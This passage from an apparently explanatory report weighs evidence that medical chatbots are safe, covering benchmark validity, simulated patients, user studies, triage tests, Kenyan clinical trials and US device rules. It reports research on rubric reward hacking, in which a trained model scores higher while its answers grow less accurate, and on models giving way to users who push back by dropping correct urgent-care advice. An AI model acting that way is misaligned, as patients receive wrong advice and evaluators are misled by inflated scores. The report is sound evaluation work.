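The man with chest pain could belong to either group. A chatbot that tells him to see his doctor this week has not made his position worse if he would otherwise have gone back to bed, but the same answer could kill him if he would otherwise have called an ambulance. A developer who says that a chatbot is safer than the alternative therefore has to specify what its users would otherwise do, and count severe errors for both the chatbot and that alternative on the same cases. A rubric average is not a rate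 of severe errors, so it can't support the third premise in either its absolute or its comparative form.

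## Whether test conversations stand for real ones

The fourth premise is that test conversations resemble real ones. In the invented test message, the man with chest pain gives his age, says how long the tightness has lasted and mentions that he is sweating. A real patient might type only "chest tight after curry, what can i take" and mention the sweating if the chatbot asks. He might also insist that he has indigestion. A chatbot that answers the full message well could do badly with the short one.

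According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model wrote most of HealthBench's conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed. The mix of subjects is at least plausible. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted 3,692 HealthBench queries by purpose and found that 37.5% were symptom checks and 19.8% were about medication. About 11% of all the queries asked what level of care a symptom needs, and just under 5% were about doses.

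Even when a test covers the right subjects, it can differ from practice in three ways. Real patients reply to the chatbot's questions, the model's training data may have included the test, and the developer may have trained the model on similar rubrics.

### A patient who answers back

HealthBench grades one reply to a fixed text, but in a consultation the chatbot has to choose what to ask. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It turned 1,387 diagnostic cases, mostly from exams and a medical journal, into records with 24 fields. Each model named the disease either after reading the whole record or after interviewing a second model, which played the patient and answered only from the record. GPT-4o was right 67.5% of the time with the record and 31.6% of the time after an interview. Across the fifteen models tested, accuracy was 13 to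 39 percentage points lower after an interview.

The models asked relevant questions but uncovered only 10% to 37% of the record, and most interviews ended before the limit of 20 turns. Some loss was inevitable, because no interview recovers every detail an exam writer included. Many of the models are also old.

Newer models still do poorly in whole consultations. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 families of models on simulated online consultations. Each patient has a script of facts and a list of worries to raise at suitable moments. In one case, a patient who has had surgery for kidney cancer asks whether postponing a scan could delay detecting a recurrence, then worries about radiation when the doctor proposes more frequent scans. The best model passed 23.4% of the public cases.

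A model passed a consultation only if it made sound clinical decisions, communicated well and used the software tools correctly, so a failure rate of three in four doesn't mean that three in four patients would come to harm. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions but lost most of its advantage through poor use of the tools. Zhu and colleagues also found that models that asked more questions tended to make better decisions but made more misleading or potentially harmful statements, a trade-off that a one-reply test would miss. They caution that longer replies may contain more claims that can be wrong.

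### Patients who say little

*PatientAgentBench*, a test from Amazon (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), covers assistants that can also book appointments and request refills. One model played each of 1,200 invented patients, and ten models took turns as the assistant. Two of the ten, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also graded every conversation, including their own. They scored six dimensions from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. The table shows five of the ten assistants.

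| Assistant | Passed clinical safety | Passed triage | Overall score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% | 4.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% | 4.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 60% | 3.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% | 3.10 |

All the assistants reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient asked for something routine, such as a refill, but had dangerous symptoms nobody had asked about. The weakest assistants sometimes withdrew correct advice to seek urgent care when the patient objected. A man who wants only the name of an antacid would test both weaknesses.

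Triage scores also depended on the patient's personality, and fell most with sceptical, terse and stoic patients, who volunteer little or play down their symptoms. GPT-5.5's average triage score differed by 0.79 points between the personality types it handled best and worst, more than its 0.69-point lead over the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that their overall score "is not a safety gate". The score is a weighted average in which clinical safety counts for 2.0 of 8.3 parts. An assistant that misses an emergency must get 1 for safety, but it would still average 4.04 if it got 5 for everything else. If it also got 1 for triage, it would average 3.36. The team therefore recommends checking each dimension separately.

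The pass rates don't estimate how often these assistants fail in practice, because the team deliberately made two-thirds of the patients medically complicated and the model graders scored safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. The simulated patients also differ somewhat from real ones. Clinicians rated the conversations 4.78 out of 5 for realism, but noticed patients using phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". Each patient's personality stays fixed, whereas a real person may become more anxious after bad news.

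Simulated patients may also express themselves too clearly. In *VeriSim* (2026), adding realistic noise to what the simulated patients said lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model, from 84.5% to 69.2%. Only experiments with human users can show how closely a simulation matches them.

### Beliefs and pressure

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) also tested how the beliefs people bring to a conversation change the answers. They used a factorial design, varying several factors in every combination to separate their effects. The test covered 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and 30 cancer treatments, half standard and half alternative.

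For each treatment, a scripted user sent five messages, starting with a request for information and ending with a request for promotional text. The researchers varied the user's framing by changing only key words, such as "effective" to "ineffective". The framing contradicted the evidence if the user promoted an alternative therapy or doubted a standard one. The researchers sent the five messages either separately or in one conversation. A model graded each set of replies out of 12, and a set counted as unsafe if it scored 5 or less or contained a critical failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

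| Share of unsafe results | Five separate messages | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing fits the evidence | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Framing contradicts the evidence | 21.2% | 8.1% |

Overall, framing that contradicted the evidence raised the unsafe rate from 5.1% to 14.4%. A test with only neutral questions would therefore make these models look safer than they are for people with mistaken beliefs. The size of the effect is less certain, because 105 of the 111 conversations with critical failures involved promotional text, which few patients ask for. The grader also matched the final human classification in only 72.7% of pilot conversations.

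Surprisingly, the chatbot was safer when it received the five messages in one long conversation than when it received each separately. The script may explain part of this. In the fourth message, the user thanks the chatbot for its advice and says he will follow it. The chatbot can check what it advised if it has the earlier conversation, but not if it receives that message alone.

Other studies found that longer conversations make answers worse. *MedPRESS* (2026) used 600 five-turn dialogues in which users push back with personal experience, other people's opinions and direct pressure. Many of the 20 model configurations began with safe advice but increasingly agreed with the user's unsafe belief, particularly when users were judging their own symptoms or resisting care. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real exchanges between patients and physicians, GPT-5 lost 11% of its initial performance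 by the third turn, and Claude Haiku lost 27.5%.

These results are compatible if a conversation helps when it contains the chatbot's own earlier good advice, and hurts when the user keeps arguing against that advice. The man who blames the curry is likely to argue, and a single graded reply can't show whether the chatbot would still tell him to call an ambulance after his third objection.

### Cases the model may have seen

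Language models learn from text on the internet, and OpenAI published HealthBench's data there. If test cases enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may repeat memorized answers it could not have worked out for a new patient.

*LiveMedBench* tries to avoid testing models on cases they were trained on by collecting new ones every week from online communities where verified physicians answer questions. It compared each model's score on all 2,756 cases with its score on cases posted after the model's training data ended, or after the model was released if the developer had not disclosed that date. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on the later cases, by at most 4.0 percentage points.

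The team sees this as a sign of contamination, but there are other explanations. Medical knowledge changes, so a model may be out of date. The newer cases may also be harder, which would lower most models' scores together. To test the effect of outdated knowledge, the team gave six models the cases from January 2026, with and without access to medical sources. Qwen3-14B fell from 15.5% on the full set to 8.7% on the January cases without the sources, but scored 15.5% with them. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8% without the sources and recovered only to 37.2% with them.

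All six models improved with the sources, so outdated knowledge probably explains part of the drop. But the team did not report the same experiment on older cases, where sources might have helped just as much.

Contamination therefore seems to have added at most a few points to scores on this test. It could matter more on HealthBench, because the published data includes the rubrics, and a model that had memorised them could write its answers to match. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, keeps its prompts secret for this reason, but that makes the test harder for outsiders to check. PatientAgentBench instead publishes its method and can generate new patients for each run.

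### Training for the rubric

A developer can also raise a model's score without using any of the test cases, by training it on similar rubrics. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one against a rubric, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of questions, the model picks up habits that earn points, including some good ones, such as asking for missing information.

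*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones that work for many questions. A model selects the criteria relevant to each question. An answer earns +1 for each desirable criterion it meets and −1 for each undesirable one, and the average is the answer's reward in training. On criteria that people had written for individual cases, models trained this way did nearly as well as models trained directly on HealthBench's own criteria. They also improved on CSEDB, a Chinese test of safety and effectiveness with different tasks and rubrics.

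The researchers also tried putting the relevant criteria in the prompt, without any training. This raised the scores of models such as GPT-5 and o3, although the criteria add little medical knowledge. Part of a rubric score therefore reflects the model's familiarity with what graders look for. Patients may also benefit when a model follows the criteria, but Yang and colleagues warn that training on rubrics could encourage stock phrases and excessive disclaimers. Their reward also gives every criterion equal weight, so a dangerous mistake lowers it no more than a minor one.

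In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the data company Scale AI found that training a model on rubric scores can make its answers worse while their scores rise. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them.

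The judges' ratings on seven-point scales suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model could gain points by adding more and lost little if the additions were false. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. OpenAI's length adjustment discourages padding but does not check whether the added text is true.

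The problem was worse with a weak grader. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers during training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly credited criteria early on and 65% later. With a better grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The trained model's HealthBench score also began to fall partway through training with the weak grader, so scoring with an independent rubric can reveal some of the damage.

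These findings come from small models and a single training run in each setting, and the judges were models, not physicians. Companies that train commercial chatbots can also combine rubrics with other checks. But the experiment shows that a model can score higher on a rubric while giving less accurate medical information, so a developer who trains on rubrics needs at least one test that doesn't use them.

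*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained on conversations from a simulator in which one language model wrote both sides. If a test also uses conversations written by a language model, it may reward familiarity with how such models portray patients.

### Who the test patients are

Test patients may also be easier to understand than real ones. Zhu and colleagues built 417 of their cases from real online consultations in China and 579 from published case reports and teaching materials. They classed 31.7% of speakers in the real consultations as having limited health literacy, compared with 5.9% in the published cases. The sources also differ in country, which may explain some of the gap, but a test built from published cases could include too few people who struggle with medical language.

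Scores vary with the patient being portrayed. When Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and changed only how the patient spoke, diagnostic accuracy differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between patients with the lowest and highest levels of education. PatientAgentBench found smaller differences in overall scores, at most 0.11 points out of 5 by age and 0.14 by gender identity. However, nine of its ten assistants had their lowest helpfulness scores with transgender patients. Vatanparvar and colleagues leave it to clinicians to decide whether that reflects bias or justified differences in care.

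Language coverage is uneven too. HealthBench includes several languages, but LiveMedBench has only English (1,568 cases) and Chinese (1,188). A good score in either language is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would serve a patient who writes in Swahili. The *InclusionMed* project screened 388 candidate tests to find ones that serve different groups of users. None of the five tests in its first release mainly represents patients and the public. The project had dropped HealthBench, which could have helped to fill that gap.

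### What artificial patients are good for

Artificial conversations also have advantages over real ones. A developer can repeat the same 5,000 conversations before every release to check whether a new model has become worse at something. The test can include rare emergencies, which might not turn up for weeks in a trial with real users. Nobody gets hurt if the chatbot gives a dangerous answer. Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) says this lets students practise without exposing real patients to unnecessary risk.

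Researchers can also change one detail of a test conversation and keep everything else the same, as Kouzy and colleagues did with the user's beliefs. They could not do this with real patients, who differ in many ways at once.

A failure on an artificial conversation is usually stronger evidence than a success. If a chatbot tells a simulated man with a heart attack to wait until morning, the developer has found a fault that needs fixing, even if the man's phrasing was a little stiff. Sending 300 such men to hospital shows that the chatbot can recognise a heart attack when a patient describes it the way they did, but real patients may describe it differently.

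The fourth premise therefore needs its own evidence. *K-Bench* provides some by comparing its simulated patients' messages with 1,151 messages from real users of another chatbot. A developer could go further by grading a sample of its own users' conversations, with their permission, and comparing the scores with those from the test.

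## What studies with patients and clinicians found

The fifth premise is that good answers lead to good decisions when people use them. A rubric can't test this, because it grades only the chatbot's reply, and the decision also depends on what the person does before and after it. The man with chest pain may forget to mention his sweating and so never get the right answer. If the chatbot does tell him to call an ambulance, he still has to read that far, believe it and make the call. To test the premise, researchers have to give people a chatbot and record what they decide.

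### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised the scenarios until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

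Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own, chose one of the five options, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

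The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named at least one relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included one, about 47% of the control group's did. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing the right level of care, which matters more for safety. Across all groups, 43% of these choices were right, and people tended to underestimate the urgency whether or not they had a chatbot.

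The control group could read a good public website, so this result doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than nothing. The participants were also volunteers working from a script, with no real symptoms. Someone in pain might describe it more fully than they did, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

### Where the conversations broke down

The table shows how much the models' performance depended on who supplied the facts.

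| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Problems began when users described the scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later.

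Users also lost information when they read the replies. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but appeared in only about a third of final answers, so roughly half the users who saw one left it out. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

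Some failures were clearly the chatbot's. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care. In another conversation, the chatbot gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Other failures began with the user. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One user explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

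The model that performed best when tested alone did not have the most successful users. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the related exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients got better results than the real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

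The models chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time, so even users who followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place. This was a separate problem from the one with diagnosis, where users missed out on much of the models' knowledge.

### A triage test without patients

Newer models might judge urgency better. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product in January 2026, within days of its launch. They used written cases instead of patients, so the study measured what the chatbot recommends but not how people would act on it.

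Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, with and without findings such as blood results and pulse. The team entered each of these 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the judgement. Half of the cases had a single right answer:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
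|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After reviewers pointed out how few emergencies the test contained, the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about these. Including them lowers the under-triage rate for emergencies to 33 in 192, or 17%.

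Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the team tested only six illnesses, even though it entered each one many times. A reviewer noted in the file published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper that most of the 16 variations barely affected the results, so the test amounts to far fewer than 960 independent trials. Race and gender made no reliable difference. The swaying remark made a difference only in borderline cases, where it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

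The chatbot did well on the cases most like that of the man with chest pain. It never under-triaged a patient with new chest pain on exertion, and it always recognised the tearing pain of the torn aorta. It did badly when the danger depended on how an illness was developing. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the version with test results included signs of approaching respiratory failure.

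Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, the chatbot over-triaged 34.4% of those whose messages included test results and 95.3% of those whose messages didn't. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot sent none of these patients to the emergency room and typically suggested a doctor's appointment.

The test also covered ChatGPT's crisis message for users at risk of suicide. In one scenario, a patient had thought of a method. The message appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included laboratory values and vital signs. Across seven such scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses, with no clear relation to the level of risk. A rubric that grades only the chatbot's written reply could miss this failure.

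### Does the answer format explain the errors?

In their prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI objected to this, and its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that it continually updates the model. It has since changed the product too. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes Health in ChatGPT, a new space that OpenAI announced in July.

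Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their cases were complete and clearly written, so the chatbot would be unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real people send. But in a real conversation the chatbot can also ask for missing information, so overall it could do better or worse than it did in the study.

Researchers at Macquarie University tested five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 cases of their own (*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026). They presented the cases both in the exam-like format and as messages a patient might type. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-like format and 70.1% with patient-style messages.

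The effect was clearest in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in four of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from six to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to 25, while the two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A test that records only the letter can therefore count a model's answer as dangerous even when the model would recommend emergency care in its own words.

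This doesn't refute the original result, though. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, and they used two of the models they were testing to classify the free-text answers. With the original study's exact prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and the diabetes case, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of the asthma versions and nine of the diabetes versions. Removing the format's restrictions improved some results and worsened others. In the examples Ramaswamy and colleagues published, the wording of ChatGPT Health's replies was also no more urgent than the letter option it chose. One reply identified probable ketoacidosis and then advised getting "medical evaluation soon".

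On the fairest reading, the product made serious errors about two illnesses in January, but this test can't show how often it makes them in ordinary use. Even with patient-style messages and no forced choice, the five models in the Macquarie team's study chose the wrong level of care in about 30% of responses. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that real-world triage will be the decisive test.

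### A safety net in Nairobi

The best evidence on real patients is about clinicians using the models that chatbots run on. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that reads an officer's notes during the visit and comments on possible mistakes. Patients never talk to the tool, and the officer makes every decision. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert must be acknowledged before the officer can continue.

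Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had used AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, also rated the notes.

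| Type of error | Reduction with AI, physicians' ratings | Reduction with AI, GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

These are relative reductions. Based on the paper's figures, physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of the errors remained.

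GPT-4.1 estimated a much larger improvement in treatment than the physicians did, although it agreed with individual physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. A language model had already coached the officers on their notes, and Korom and colleagues suggest that this may have made another language model more likely to rate the notes highly. Training a chatbot to score well on a rubric carries the same risk, but here clinicians were doing the learning.

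The physicians' ratings could have a milder form of the same problem, because the physicians judged the notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit from the AI. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients answered this call for fewer than 40% of visits. Their behaviour was also a poor sign of the quality of their care. Patients who the physicians judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

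Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and its quality team found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, seen by an officer in the group without AI. The tool, running in the background, produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs that the officer could not see. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen, seen by an officer in the AI group. The tool recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw the alert, because the display was still unreliable in the study's early weeks.

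OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and employed several of its authors. The physicians did not know who had used the tool, which protects the comparison to some extent, but OpenAI still helped to run a test of its own model.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

Another team then ran a trial with a patient outcome as its main measure, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team included Penda staff but no authors from OpenAI. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool still used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

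The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The trial therefore neither showed that the tool prevents treatment failure nor ruled out a useful benefit.

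As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes, with about 1.7 times the odds for each. But Agweyu and colleagues found no reliable improvement in particular decisions, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics or started treatment for high blood pressure. The AI group identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Some of the gain in ratings may therefore reflect changes in what officers wrote down rather than in how they cared for patients.

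The patients' illnesses may also explain the result. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Some benefits also take longer than fourteen days to appear. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she had missed the signs, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later.

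The trial also tested how well clinicians supervise such a tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these decisions clinically justified. Since most alerts were sound, the usual mistake was probably to ignore good advice, and developers who rely on clinicians to filter out bad answers should expect the same problem.

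Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, and the rate of death or hospital admission was about the same in the two groups (0.3% with AI, 0.4% without). By the rule of three, finding no related events among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,600, and the rate could be higher if the reviewers missed any.

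### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients itself, which is much closer to consultation use than reading a clinician's notes, as the model in Nairobi did. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston who used AMIE between April and November 2025. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE in the five days before it. AMIE asked about the symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor or nurse practitioner, who received the transcript.

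The study had no control group. It tested whether the arrangement could work safely. A physician watched every conversation live by video call, ready to stop it if AMIE's advice might cause harm, if the patient became very distressed or might hurt someone, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they stepped in with remarks three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. The first two remarks concern the kind of omission that could be fatal for the man with chest pain. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and these patients were at fairly low risk because clinic staff had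 already sent anyone with an apparent emergency elsewhere. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and participants needed a computer and good English.

Two patients missed their appointments, so the analysis covers 98. Eight weeks later, three doctors read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities contained it, or something very close, in 90% of cases. Its top three contained it in 75%, and its first choice was right in 56%. But in 52 of the 98 cases, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no diagnostic test had confirmed it. In many of these cases the clinician had probably seen AMIE's list first, so the final diagnoses used to score AMIE were not fully independent of it.

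Other physicians compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. This is an impressive result, given that AMIE had no examination or medical record to work from. It doesn't show that AMIE's plans would be safe to follow, because the researchers didn't show them to the patients or their clinicians.

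Patients liked AMIE, and their attitudes towards AI improved after they used it. Nobody measured whether they recovered faster or whether their care differed from what they would otherwise have received. The man with chest pain could not have taken part, because the clinic would have sent him to the emergency department.

### What a newer model could change

The Oxford experiment and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored less than half as much as GPT-5 on HealthBench. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that. These results may not hold for the models people use at the end of 2026.

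A newer model could plausibly fix several of the failures in the Oxford study. It could give two people with the same headache the same advice, judge urgency better, and ask the man about sweating when he mentions only a tight chest. It could end with one clear instruction instead of leaving users to choose among two or three diagnoses, as the older models did. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models are likely to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will also do better.

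Better medical knowledge alone would have changed little in their experiment. Given all the facts, the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more knowledge could have added at most about five percentage points. People using the models scored 60 points lower than the models alone. To close that gap, models would have to get better at drawing facts out of people and conveying advice to them.

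Other findings reflect how people use the tool, and a better model may not change them. In Nairobi, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% in its first month, which could have been chance. The reduction was 12.7% after Penda made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The model was GPT-4o throughout. The share of visits in which officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% at the start to 20% by the end. The starting rate was about the same as the silent version recorded among officers who couldn't see the alerts.

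In the NOHARM study of severe errors, physicians made better plans with a newer model, GPT-5.4, but they also often left out its good suggestions.

Favourable results can also go out of date. Live supervision might have worked in Boston partly because the physicians expected an experimental system to make mistakes. If a newer model is right more often, its users may check it less, and the remaining mistakes could do more damage. These studies cannot show whether that happens, because none compared an older model with a newer one on the same patients.

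### What happened to the patients

Only the two Kenyan studies compared health outcomes between patients whose care involved AI and patients whose care didn't. They measured how patients felt after eight days, treatment failure within 14 days, hospital admissions and deaths. None of these differed reliably between the groups. In both studies, the model's advice reached patients only through a trained clinician.

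Even a well-run trial can miss a real effect if it has too few patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a simple trial that randomised individual patients would need about 10,800 in each group, more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial had. A trial that randomised clinicians would need even more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Deaths are rarer, at about six in 10,000 patients in the Kenyan trial, so a trial would need about 78,000 patients per group to have the same chance of detecting a halving of the death rate.

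For people who consult a chatbot alone, there is evidence only about what they decide in an imagined illness. The Oxford participants did not have the illnesses they were asked about, and the patients in the ChatGPT Health test were fictional. Neither study can show how many people delay treatment because of a chatbot's answer, how many seek help in time because of one, or what happens to either group.

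None of these studies tested whether a higher rubric score leads to better health. That would require giving similar patients chatbots with different scores and tracking their health afterward. The closest test was the Oxford comparison of three models, in which models that performed better on their own did not lead users to make better decisions. For chatbots used without a clinician, the fifth premise therefore failed in the one experiment here that tested it with people, and it has not been tested with patients who are actually ill.

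## What US regulators ask for

A company in the United States may have to produce this kind of evidence before it releases a chatbot, depending on whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank in Washington, the maker of a medical device must show a reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and riskier devices go through stricter testing and review. If the chatbot isn't considered a medical device, the company can release it without showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) anything.

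### When a chatbot is a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

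In 2016 Congress removed some software for clinicians from the definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, and the training organisation CITI Program describe the four criteria that a program has to meet:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical reference.
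3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't make the decision itself.
4. The professional can check the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

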